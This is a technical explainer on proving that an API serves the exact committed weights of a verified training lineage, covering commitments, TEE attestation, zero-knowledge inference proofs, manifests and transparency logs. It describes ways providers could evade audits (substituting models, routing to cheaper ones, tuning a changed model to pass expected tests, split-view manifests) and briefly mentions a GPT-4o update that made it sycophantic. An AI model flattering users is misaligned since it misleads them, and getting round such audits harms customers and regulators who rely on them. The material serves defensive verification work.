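# Proving that a production API serves the final checkpoint of a verified training lineage

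## What a training lineage proves, and what an API can change afterwards

Most people who use a large language model never have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to an application programming interface (API), at an address called an endpoint, and receive text in return. The company that operates the endpoint, the provider, may be the model's developer or a third party that hosts the model. Either way, the customer sees a model name and some text, and trusts that the named model produced the text.

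Cryptographers have begun to build proofs of which starting point, data and algorithm produced a model. A chain of these proofs, one for each stage of training, makes up a training lineage. It ends at a short value that commits the developer to one particular set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chain doesn't cover the machines that answer requests, so a developer could hold a valid lineage for one model and serve another. Showing that the API serves the final checkpoint takes separate evidence, which can come from cryptographic proofs of individual answers, hardware that signs a record of what it loaded, or checks on a sample of outputs.

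### The basic tools

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment of training. A developer might save one every thousand steps and release the last. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The function SHA-256, for example, turns a checkpoint of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight changes the result. A hash only identifies a file. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that it reveals nothing about the process that produced the checkpoint.

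A commitment adds secrecy to the fingerprint. The committer combines a message m, here the weights, with a random number r and publishes c = Com(m; r). *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes commitments as hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open c to a different m. A developer that publishes c in January can show a regulator the weights in June, and the regulator can check that they are the weights committed to in January. Hiding requires the random number, because without it anyone with a copy of a public model could hash the copy and see whether it matched.

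A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier, such as a customer, auditor or regulator, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer can use one to prove that its committed weights score 80% on a benchmark without showing anyone the weights.

Attestation relies on hardware instead of mathematics. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor or GPU whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter by normal means. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software, and sometimes which data, the TEE loaded. The hash it contains is called the measurement. With Intel's TDX, for example, the platform measures a virtual machine at launch, and a customer compares the signed measurement with the expected one.

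### What the lineage establishes

Take a model made in three stages. The developer trains a base model on a large corpus, fine-tunes it on examples of instructions and answers, and then gives it safety training. After each stage the developer publishes a commitment to the weights: C₁, C₂ and finally C. It also publishes commitments to the three datasets. The proof for the safety training then has this statement:

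*The prover knows weights W₂, a dataset D₃ and weights W such that C₂ opens to W₂, the published data commitment opens to D₃, the declared algorithm run on W₂ and D₃ gives W, and C opens to W.*

The proofs for the earlier stages have the same form. They are linked because each stage's output commitment is an input to the next stage.

A verifier who accepts all three proofs knows that weights opening C exist, that the prover held them, and that they were produced by running the declared algorithms on the committed data in the declared order. Because the commitment is binding, the developer cannot later present other weights as the end of the lineage. Balan and colleagues note that a proof of training confirms only that a model trained as declared exists. The data may still be poor, the model may be unsafe, and the developer may have trained W further afterwards.

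Some work called "proof of training" does not prove a training lineage. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. This certifies the score but not the history of the weights, because proving training steps is slow. *zkLLMPoT* cites Kaizen, an earlier system that did prove them, at about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. For language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time to prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning (which trains a small add-on and freezes the rest) at two to four minutes. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

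*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less compute-intensive method, which keeps a tamper-evident log of every update and uses occasional replays to catch false entries. On a 2-billion-parameter run, logging added at most 19% to the training time. But the verifier needs at least the final weights, so the method certifies nothing to a customer who has only API access. A fully proven lineage for a frontier model therefore remains hypothetical, and even if one existed, it would not prove that the API serves its final checkpoint.

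### The missing claim

For a request x and a response y, the claim that a customer wants is roughly "the weights at the end of the lineage produced y". To make it exact, one more ingredient is necessary. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling rule σ, together with random numbers s, picks one. Write Gen(W, x; σ, s) for the text that results. The claim is then:

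*There are weights W and a random number r such that C = Com(W; r) and y = Gen(W, x; σ, s).*

The verifier knows C, x, y and σ, while the provider keeps W and r secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes this arrangement in practice, with the provider publishing the commitment once and returning a proof with every answer.

Under ordinary sampling every token has a nonzero probability, so almost any text is a possible output of almost any model. A provider free to choose s could also try values until it got a text it preferred. The sampling rule therefore has to be public, and the random numbers have to come from a source the provider does not control.

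Providers commonly add hidden instructions before the customer's text, add retrieved documents, or filter the answer. The x in the claim is the full input that reached the model, including these additions. If a filter rewrites y, the equation fails even when the weights are right.

Both halves of the claim have to name the same C. A proof of inference without a shared commitment confirms only that some model or other gives y on x, as Balan and colleagues note, and a proof of training confirms only that some model or other has the stated history. Put side by side, the two do not show that it is one model. (Making the commitments match is harder than it sounds, since training and inference provers often round the weights differently.)

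The claim comes in three strengths:

- *This response.* The equation holds for one pair (x, y).
- *All responses in a period.* The equation holds for every pair that left the endpoint between two dates. This needs a complete record of the traffic as well, or the provider could simply produce proofs for its honest answers.
- *These weights are loaded on this machine.* At a given moment, a given machine held W in memory. Neither x nor y appears.

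Proving that one response came from the final checkpoint does not prove the same for a whole period, because a provider can use a substitute model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) models an endpoint that answers each request from a substitute with probability ρ. It argues that a small ρ is the economically important case, since the provider saves money while most responses stay genuine.

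The claim about loading is the easiest to mistake for the others. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that can happen inside a TEE after a clean measurement. An attacker may overwrite the weights, divert execution to other code, or corrupt the router that chooses among several models in the same virtual machine. The attestation stays valid because it describes how the TEE started. The paper's remedy requires the machine to show also that the requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote to its output. In tests on decision trees and small neural networks, requests took on average 1.07 and 2.13 times as long. Whether the approach works for a large language model on GPUs is an open question.

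### How endpoint and checkpoint part

Between the published C and the text on a customer's screen there are many places where something else can slip in:

- The provider answers with a cheaper model, such as an older release of the same family or a smaller sibling.
- A router sends part of the traffic elsewhere when load is high. Gateway settings and traffic-splitting rules can do this, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, with no change to any model file.
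- The provider quantizes the weights, meaning that it stores or computes with them at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. Some outputs change and the name stays.
- Someone fine-tunes the model further, or attaches an adapter, a small set of separately trained weights. An adapter is awkward for a verifier who only hashes files: the base checkpoint on disk still matches, and the model that answers is a different one.
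- The serving software reloads other weights while it runs, after the hardware took its measurement.
- A reseller's relay accepts the request and passes it on, perhaps to the advertised model.
- An intruder or an insider tampers with the weights or the serving software. Early in 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling model APIs, which stole cloud credentials and cluster secrets. Access of that kind could be enough to change what an endpoint serves.

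Most of these changes can result from dishonesty or ordinary operations. A provider may quantize a model to pocket the savings, or quantization may be a default that an engineer didn't think to announce. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats changes made without intent to deceive as the normal case. One of its examples is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model's public name stayed the same throughout.

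Ristea and Mavroudis also tested whether a dated, "pinned" model name guarantees a fixed configuration. OpenAI's older API returned a field, `system_fingerprint`, that supposedly identifies the configuration behind each answer. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 69,600 times to six model names. The most stable name, a snapshot dated May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one covered only 18.8% of the answers. The undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223. The results show that a model name does not guarantee a fixed configuration. They do not show that the weights changed, because hardware and serving software may also affect the fingerprint and OpenAI has not published its exact meaning. The fingerprint, the only metadata on offer, therefore cannot establish which weights produced an answer.

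A dishonest change is harder for a verifier to detect than an accidental one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes the configuration, then tunes the new one to behave like the old one on the tests the provider expects. A test that catches every accidental change may miss this one completely.

Some changes to a deployment are legitimate, and a verifier has to decide which. *CertClaim* (2026) observes that existing audits compare the endpoint with a single reference configuration, as though deployments never changed. *API-TAIL* counts an endpoint as honest if any configuration on a list of acceptable ones explains its answers. The formal claim is stricter than either, because quantized weights do not open the commitment C even if the provider discloses them. An honest provider that quantizes would therefore have to prove the quantization as another stage of the lineage.

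It also matters who runs the endpoint. A developer that serves its own closed model has the weights and the random number r, so it can make any proof it likes, while the verifier has neither and cannot recompute anything. When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the verifier can download the checkpoint and run it. The party to suspect is then the host, because it sells the same named model as its competitors and gains from serving it more cheaply. A relay holds no weights and can only forward evidence from upstream. *KBF* (2026), an audit method for relays, therefore tests the endpoint as a whole and does not try to isolate the weights.

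### Who wants the link

An evaluation applies only to the model tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly audit results go out of date. He had models from five providers decide on startup investments, varying only the founder's name and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months with 248,400 API calls. A year after he audited four models in September 2025, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access path he used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. New York City, meanwhile, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

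Facchini asks for a version record with every response, which is close to the claim about a single response above. But part of what he calls version drift comes from new filters or default settings around an unchanged model, and a proof about weights would not detect those changes.

Regulators who approve a specific model have the same problem with higher stakes. After reports in late 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, authorities in several jurisdictions acted, yet according to Ristea and Mavroudis it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one replaced it. Customers also have an interest in verification because they pay for a particular model. Those who pay a provider to fine-tune a model have to check both that the provider trained it faithfully and that the API serves the resulting model.

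Developers want to link the API to a checkpoint for their own protection, since a developer that can prove which version of a model is running can also notice when an insider has tampered with it. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development for over 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), singles out this kind of proof as technically tractable and commercially useful. It cites Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that signs outputs so that they can be traced to a specific set of weights.

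The same report describes the tools' limits. Confidential computing, the use of TEEs for whole workloads, requires trust in the chip maker and typically does not yet suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Zero-knowledge proofs have been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference they prove, though the gap is closing. Recomputed answers may not match the originals, because GPUs do not always produce the same output from the same input.

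### Whether anyone has built the whole pipeline

In 2025, Balan and colleagues proposed a framework that divides a complete chain into six steps: verifying the raw data, processing it into a training set, training, evaluation, inference, and unlearning (the removal of particular data from a trained model). Whoever runs a step would check the previous step's commitments, do the work, commit to the result and prove that they did all this honestly. Balan and colleagues advise against a single proof of the whole chain, partly because it would require proving the training again for every answer.

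Balan and colleagues found that no implementation of the full chain existed. Researchers had worked on the steps one at a time, often with incompatible proof systems. Balan and colleagues name ZKAudit as the exception at the last link, because its proofs of training and of inference connect directly. Its audits cost between $108 and $8,456, on models far smaller than today's. Balan and colleagues also noticed the serving problem in work on unlearning, where a company could prove that it had removed someone's data and then keep serving the old model.

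Two systems from 2026 come closer, both using hardware. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) define attestations for data processing, training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and inference, and explain how to chain them by matching hashes. Their design covers most of the framework, but in their experiments they don't take any single model through every stage. They train GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and fine-tune and query other models with up to 8 billion.

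*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published hash of a base model, so its chain doesn't cover pretraining. The provider records hashes of intermediate results during both fine-tuning and inference, and the client later picks blocks of the computation for a TEE to redo. Recording added 11 to 28% to the fine-tuning time of a 14-billion-parameter model. Detection is probabilistic, so if a provider corrupts a tenth of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten, the client catches it about 65% of the time. Still, the method provides the link that Balan and colleagues found missing, between a verified fine-tune and the answers it gives, for a model of a size that people deploy.

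Cryptographic proofs alone do not yet cover the whole path from training to serving. Xia and colleagues' November 2026 survey sorts systems into proofs of inference, proofs of training and audits of finished checkpoints, and every system in their comparison falls under just one of these. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference, and attributed this to the cost of the proofs. That cost is falling quickly, however. Xia and colleagues list a prover from the vendor Attestable that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on a single GPU.

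## Carrying the final checkpoint's commitment to the endpoint

A training lineage ends at a commitment C to the final checkpoint's weights, and the evidence from the endpoint has to refer to those same weights. A verifier usually can't check this by comparing two strings, because training proofs, inference proofs and attestations identify the weights by different kinds of values. One model can therefore have three identifiers that look unrelated.

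### Three identifiers for one model

Liang and colleagues build the commitment in zkLLMPoT, their system for proving a checkpoint's score, from a cryptographic group. This is a set of elements that anyone can add together, but where nobody can feasibly work out how many copies of an element went into a sum. They arrange the weights as a matrix M and publish one group element for each row i:

*Cᵢ = Mᵢ₁g₁ + Mᵢ₂g₂ + … + ρᵢh*

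Here g₁, g₂, … and h are fixed public elements, and ρᵢ is a random number that hides the row. To open a row to different weights, the developer would have to find a relation among the public elements, which is infeasible. A verifier can also combine the row commitments into a commitment to a weighted sum of the rows without seeing any row. The developer commits once per checkpoint, which took 138 to 206 seconds on one A100 GPU for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

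Some inference provers use hashes instead of groups. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) treats a block of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points as there are weights, which gives a list of values called a Reed–Solomon encoding. Lists from two different blocks differ in more than half of their places, so checking a modest number of random places exposes a substitution. The lists are fixed by a tree of hashes in which each hash covers the two below it, so the hashes near the top cover everything underneath. But every proof reveals a few values from the lists. Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct all the weights after about 19,000 proofs, so the system as built suits only open-weight models.

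An attestation, by contrast, typically reports an ordinary file hash, the same kind of identifier that supply-chain tools use. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) attaches signed claims about a model to the hash of its exact bytes, because a file name or version tag can later point to something else. But a file hash also depends on bytes that have nothing to do with the model. If an engineer splits a checkpoint into twenty files instead of ten, every file's hash changes even though the weights stay the same. File hashes also lack the algebraic structure that makes it possible to combine row commitments.

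### Showing that two identifiers cover the same weights

The simplest solution is to use a single identifier. If the training prover and the inference prover both take C as a public input, the verifier only has to compare two strings. *NanoZK* (2026) does this for inference, where the proof for each layer takes a commitment to the model as a public input. A training proof that ended at the same value would connect to it directly. But the two provers would have to use the same group as well as the same rounding. *NanoZK* uses Pallas and zkLLMPoT uses BLS12-381, and an element of one group has no meaning in the other.

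Sharing a format also ties a developer to old technology. A model whose lineage was complete in 2026 may still be in service when much faster inference provers exist, and those provers may well need a different kind of commitment. A method for linking the old commitment to a new one later is therefore useful.

#### Opening both at a random point

Proof systems calculate in a field, a number system in which results wrap around at a fixed size. If two commitments use the same field, one random test can compare them, whatever their formats. The test, which Liang and colleagues rely on throughout zkLLMPoT, turns the list of weights into a polynomial. Pad the list with zeros to a length of 2ⁿ, number the positions in binary, and write W(b) for the weight at position b = (b₁, …, bₙ). The polynomial is

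*W̃(u) = Σ W(b) · Π (bₖuₖ + (1 − bₖ)(1 − uₖ))*

where the sum runs over all positions b and the product over k from 1 to n. If u is itself a position, the product equals 1 for b = u and 0 for every other b, so the polynomial gives back the weight stored there. But u can be any list of n field elements, which makes the test possible.

For example, a model with two weights, 3 and 5, has the polynomial 3(1 − u) + 5u, or 3 + 2u. Changing the 5 to a 6 makes the polynomial 3 + 3u. The two polynomials agree only at u = 0, and a verifier who draws u at random from a large field will almost never draw 0.

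The same reasoning applies to a real model. If two lists of weights differ anywhere, the difference between their polynomials is a nonzero polynomial D. Each variable in D has a power of at most one, so the total degree of D is at most n. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree d equals zero at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. Two different models therefore pass with probability at most n/|F|.

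A model with 400 billion parameters needs padding to 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the error is at most 39/2¹²⁸, roughly 10⁻³⁷. Doubling the model's size raises this bound only to 40/2¹²⁸.

In practice the test has three steps:

1. The provider publishes both commitments, C from the lineage and C′ from the endpoint.
2. The verifier draws u, which for this model means 39 random field elements. (Hashing C and C′ together can replace the verifier's draw, so that nobody has to be online.)
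3. The provider proves that C opens at u to some value y, and that C′ opens at u to the same y.

The order matters because a provider that knew u in advance could adjust one weight of a substitute model until the two values matched. The value y also reveals a little about the weights, since it is a weighted sum of all of them. A provider with a closed model would therefore keep y inside a commitment and prove only that the two values are equal. The figure of 39/2¹²⁸ covers only the comparison, and the proofs in step 3 add their own small error probabilities.

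The main burden is producing a commitment for each format. Liang and colleagues measured commitment times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, on models of up to 13 billion. If that rate held, committing to 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours on one A100. That is slow, but a developer would have to do it only once per release.

#### When the fields differ

The two commitments often use different fields. zkLLMPoT calculates modulo a prime of about 2²⁵⁵, while *Sable* uses one just below 2³¹. A weight of −3 becomes p − 3 modulo p, so it has a different representation in each system. The verifier can't send the same random point to both, and even honest provers would return values with no visible relation. The small field also gives a dishonest provider a 39/2³¹ chance of passing the check, about one in 55 million, so it could eventually succeed by retrying. Solberg draws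 random challenges from larger extension fields for this reason.

The provers can get around the mismatch by comparing ordinary integers. Suppose every weight is an integer between −127 and 127, as in *Sable*. After the provider has published both commitments, a coin is tossed for each position, and each prover adds up the weights whose coins came up heads. With 2³⁹ weights, the total stays below 2⁴⁶ in absolute value, so it can't wrap around in a field of 64 or 255 bits, and both systems should arrive at the same integer. If the lists differ at some position, at most one outcome of that position's coin lets the totals agree, whatever the other coins show. A false match therefore has a probability of at most one half, and 128 repetitions reduce this bound to 2⁻¹²⁸. A 31-bit field also works if the prover adds up the weights in blocks of about four million.

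This takes 128 passes over the weights instead of one. It also requires a proof that every weight lies in the stated range, since an oversized value could wrap around in one field but not the other. For closed models, Solberg suggests doing the range proof once per release.

#### Proving a file hash

To connect C to an attestation, a provider could prove in zero knowledge that the committed weights, written out as a file, have the reported SHA-256 hash. This is difficult because SHA-256 shuffles, rotates and combines individual bits, while a proof system adds and multiplies field elements, so the prover has to represent each bit separately and give it its own equations. A 400-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight occupies 800 gigabytes. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so hashing the model takes 12.5 billion steps.

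Solberg gives a figure of 2.8 microseconds per step on one GPU for BLAKE3, a hash function that is easier to prove than SHA-256. This counts only the part of the proof that checks the equations. At that rate, the whole file would take nearly ten hours, and SHA-256 would take longer. That is a lot of computation for comparing two identifiers, but it is no longer absurd if a developer does it once per release.

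#### Trusting someone who holds the weights

A program in a TEE can make the proof unnecessary by reading the file, computing both the file hash and the algebraic commitment, and returning the pair with an attestation. The verifier checks that the attested measurement matches a published program that does exactly this. The model doesn't have to fit into the TEE's memory, because the program can hash the file piece by piece and commit to the matrix row by row. But it should do both in a single pass, because the machine's operator controls the disk and could swap the file between passes.

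Existing tools such as AICert do part of this. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes AICert as tying a model's output weights to its training configuration and the hashes of its datasets, using a security chip that records what a machine booted. AICert would also need an algebraic commitment to connect to a proof of inference.

An auditor with access to the weights can do the same job without special hardware, and the verifier then trusts an institution instead of a chip maker. *AIBoMGen* takes a similar approach, with a training platform that acts as a neutral third party. The platform runs each job in a fixed workflow, hashes the resulting files and signs the list. Customers can't run their own code on it, so they can't falsify its records. The prototype handles only classification and regression models, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave deployment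 to future work. For a frontier model, the harder part would be persuading a developer to let an outside party handle its weights.

#### Publishing the weights

If the weights are public, anyone can check the commitment without having to trust anyone else. They can download the checkpoint, compute its file hash, run the published conversion program and recompute the commitment. *Sable* relies on this and uses a public registry that lists the weight commitment and a digest of every other constant in the calculation, so anyone can check both. Solberg insists that the server must never supply either value. The constants include tables that stand in for functions such as the exponential, so a server that chose the tables could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

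#### Converted weights

All of these methods test for equality, so they correctly reject quantized weights, and quantization therefore needs its own proof. Even zkLLMPoT commits to an integer copy, made by scaling and rounding. A proof of quantization shows that C opens to W, that C′ opens to W′, and that running the published program Q on W gives W′. *Sable* does not prove this step, since its guarantee covers only the integer model, whereas *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves once, at setup, how the deployed bit strings decode into the weights that later proofs use. Merging a fine-tuned adapter into a base model also needs its own proof, because the merged file matches neither input.

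### Attempts to link training to outputs

Two projects have tried to carry evidence about training towards a model's outputs. The first, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), proves that a released model came from a public starting checkpoint, under a declared training program and a committed list of datasets. Its system trains only small low-rank adapters and needs 17 to 31 seconds to prove a step on 2,048 tokens. It then folds the proofs of all steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. This proof doesn't cover the model's responses, so a provider would also need an inference prover that accepts the same commitment, or one of the equality proofs above, to prove anything about them.

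*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) starts from the response. In its example, a doctor asks about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients and wants an answer from a model trained on that hospital's authorised records. *ZKPROV* ties the response to committed weights, and the weights to signed metadata about the dataset. It saves time by not proving the training steps, and its proofs take less than a second.

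The saving weakens the claim about training. Namazi and colleagues describe a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the dataset, which is less than each stage of a training lineage has to prove. *ZKPROV* therefore extends its proof to the response by giving up the lineage's strongest guarantee.

### From an API name to a commitment

Customers ask for a model by name, so somebody has to state which commitment the name stands for. A provider can do this in a manifest, a signed file that describes a deployment. A useful manifest would contain at least:

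- the API name, and the dated version behind it if the name is an alias such as "latest";
- the final commitment C, the identifier of the weights in service, and the proof that connects them;
- the dates between which the entry holds, so that the provider can't present an old manifest as current;
- the hash of the previous manifest.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) shows how a team can keep such records. The institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4 models and wrote a manifest after each of five stages: continued pretraining, fine-tuning, conversion, deployment and evaluation. The deployment manifest lists the training run, the directory of the weights, the served name and the endpoint's address. The team keeps a model's identity separate from its endpoint name so that several versions can run behind one name and engineers can still tell them apart.

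These manifests record the links but don't prove them. To connect continued pretraining with fine-tuning, the software compares the path where one run saved its checkpoint with the path from which the next run loaded it, and marks the link as a path match if they are the same. The paths would still match if someone had overwritten the file in between. The link from conversion to deployment gets a higher grade because the launch script reads the converter's manifest directly, but the server could still load something else after the script reads a correct manifest. These records are good enough for a team that wants to know why a benchmark score dropped, but they don't help a customer who suspects the provider, because the provider writes them.

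A signature doesn't change this, because it only shows who made a statement. In a manifest that proves its links, a training proof would replace the path match, a proof of conversion would replace the converter's note, and each response would come with a proof or an attestation that identifies C′. A verifier could then reject a false entry even if the provider had signed it. The gate Tan and colleagues propose falls between the two kinds of manifest. It checks signatures and file hashes before admitting a model to a trusted environment, and blocks or quarantines a model whose evidence is insufficient. This detects a file swapped before admission, but not a change the provider makes afterwards.

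### Names that stand for several models

When a provider releases a new version, it usually moves the alias in stages. It might send 5% of requests to the new model, watch for problems and then raise the share. During the rollout, which can last a few hours or days, two commitments are correct for one name. The manifest can list both with dates, but a customer checking a particular answer also needs to know which one applies. The simplest fix is to return the identifier with every response. *Sable*'s proofs already work this way, because the statement they prove includes the weight commitment along with the prompt and the answer.

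Some endpoints permanently serve several models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Both models were legitimate, so a verifier who accepted only one model's commitment would have accused an honest provider of substitution.

A provider in this position could label each response with the commitment of the model that produced it, but the label would also reveal when a safeguard was triggered. It could instead prove in zero knowledge that one of the listed models produced the response, without revealing which. This hides the routing, but a provider could then send every request to the cheapest model on the list and still pass each check. *API-TAIL*'s list of acceptable configurations has the same weakness.

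To close the loophole, the provider commits to the routing rule as well as the models, and proves that the rule, applied to this request, selects the model that answered. If the router is a small classifier, the extra proof should take little computation compared with proving the answer itself. Proving the selection is harder if the rule depends on server load, because the load on the provider's machines can't be verified from the request.

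### Showing everyone the same commitment

Even with fully proved manifests, a provider could deceive its audiences by giving them different ones. It could show a regulator a manifest with commitment C, whose lineage includes safety training, and send customers a manifest with the commitment to an earlier checkpoint. Both manifests would carry valid signatures and proofs, and neither audience could see the other's copy.

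A public append-only log addresses this. The log keeps all manifests in a hash tree and regularly publishes the tree's signed root hash. A customer accepts a manifest only with a proof that it is in the log, which takes about 20 hashes for a million entries. A second kind of proof shows that today's tree extends yesterday's, so the operator can't quietly delete or rewrite an entry. The provider can still sign two manifests for one name, but it has to put both where regulators, customers and journalists can find them. Sigstore already runs such a log for signatures on software packages.

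If a log uses hiding commitments, an observer can't tell a new model from a fresh commitment to the old one, because two commitments to the same weights look unrelated when they use different random numbers. Providers may need fresh commitments fairly often, because each one in FlashProve, Anthropic's inference prover, can be used for at most 688,127 batches of requests. The provider should therefore log each renewal with an equality proof showing that it commits to the same weights as the previous entry.

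Who runs the log also matters. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine TEEs with a transparency service that records a model's history from training to deployment. They treat the service as trusted in their threat model and expect both model vendors and independent parties to operate such services. A vendor that ran its own log could keep two trees and show each audience a different one. To catch this, customers have to compare the signed tree heads they receive, either with one another or through independent witnesses who sign only one version.

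## Cryptographic proofs of inference against committed weights

Once an endpoint has a commitment that leads back to the training lineage, the provider can prove that the committed weights produced a particular answer. Such a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and as Solberg points out, anyone can check it later without the weights. The main drawback is the computing time needed to make the proof, which in the fastest published systems is roughly 40 to 95 times that of running the model.

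### Turning a forward pass into equations

In a forward pass, a model processes a text once and gives every possible next token a score. Most of the computation is multiplying matrices of weights by matrices of intermediate results. Between these multiplications, the model applies a few other functions, mainly softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size.

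A proof system can only add and multiply whole numbers modulo a prime, so the provider first converts the model to integers. A weight of 0.73, for example, might become 93 if the unit is 1/128. The conversion has to specify every rounding step exactly, because a rounding difference can change one token and therefore all the tokens after it. The proof covers this integer version, although providers normally serve a floating-point one.

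A dishonest provider can exploit wraparound. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 4 equals 5, so a provider could enter 5 as the product and still satisfy the equation. Sable, Solberg's system, uses a prime just below 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹. Solberg therefore proves, for every operation, bounds that keep both sides of each equation below that prime. The older systems zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of about 2²⁵⁵ and 2²⁵⁴, which are so large that intermediate results don't wrap around. But numbers that large don't fit into one machine word, so the arithmetic is slower.

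### Checking a matrix product

The verifier can't afford to redo the matrix products. The sumcheck protocol makes it possible to confirm one by checking a few random values. Take a layer with weights W and input X, for which the provider reports the output Y = WX:

```
W = | 1  2 |     X = | 5  6 |     Y = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and turn each matrix into a polynomial, as in the test for comparing two commitments:

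*W̃(u, k) = 1 + 2u + k*

*X̃(k, v) = 5 + 2k + v*

*Ỹ(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv*

Setting u = 1 and k = 0 in the first polynomial gives 3, the weight in row 1 and column 0. The rule for multiplying matrices becomes

*Ỹ(u, v) = W̃(u, 0)·X̃(0, v) + W̃(u, 1)·X̃(1, v)*

and it holds for all u and v, including values that don't correspond to any row or column. The check has five steps:

1. The verifier draws random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3, and computes Ỹ(2, 3) = 100 from the reported output.
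2. The provider sends the polynomial g(k) = W̃(2, k)·X̃(k, 3), which is (5 + k)(8 + 2k), or 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier draws another random number, say k = 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
5. The provider reveals W̃(2, 4) = 9 and X̃(4, 3) = 16, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the provider had reported 20 instead of 19 in the top left corner. Ỹ(2, 3) would then be 102, and the true g would fail step 3. The provider would have to send a different polynomial, such as 41 + 18k + 2k², which adds up to 102. But at k = 4 this gives 145, while the values in step 5 still multiply to 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a false one almost never passes when the verifier draws k from a large field. Sable draws these challenges from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements.

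Larger matrices need more rounds, one for each binary digit of the column number. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes 69 billion multiplications. Sumcheck takes 12 rounds, and in each round the provider sends three numbers that specify a quadratic polynomial.

Step 5 leaves two values to confirm. The value of W̃ must match the committed weights. X is usually the output of the previous layer, so the value of X̃ becomes the claim to prove about that layer. The proof works backward from the response until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows.

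### Lookup tables for softmax and normalization

Softmax uses the exponential function, which is hard to compute using only integer addition and multiplication. The provider and verifier therefore agree on a table of its values. A small table for e⁻ˣ, with outputs in thousandths, might contain the pairs (0, 1000), (1, 368), (2, 135) and (3, 50).

Suppose softmax receives the scores 7, 6 and 5. Subtracting each from the largest gives 0, 1 and 2, and the table gives 1000, 368 and 135, which add up to 1503. The first score's share is 1000/1503, or 665 thousandths, rounded down. A field has no division with rounding, so the provider supplies the quotient 665 and the remainder 505. It then proves that 665 × 1503 + 505 = 1,000,000 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 1502. Normalization needs a square root, which the provider can supply with a proof that its square is close enough to the original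 number.

The verifier also has to know that every pair came from the table. Sable uses a method called LogUp for this. A random challenge first compresses each pair into a single number. Call the numbers the provider used a₁, a₂ and so on, the numbers in the table t₁, t₂ and so on, and let mⱼ be how often the provider used tⱼ. The provider then proves, at a random point α, that

*Σ 1/(α − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ)*

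A forged pair such as (1, 400) adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ at almost every α.

Wraparound also lets a forged pair go undetected if a provider uses it p times, because its contribution, p/(α − a), is then zero modulo p. This could happen in practice, since running one 16,384-token text through the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and proving each group's count separately.

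### Opening the weight commitment

So far the provider could have used any weights. The provider links the computation to the final checkpoint by opening the commitment, which proves claims such as W̃(2, 4) = 9 against the published value.

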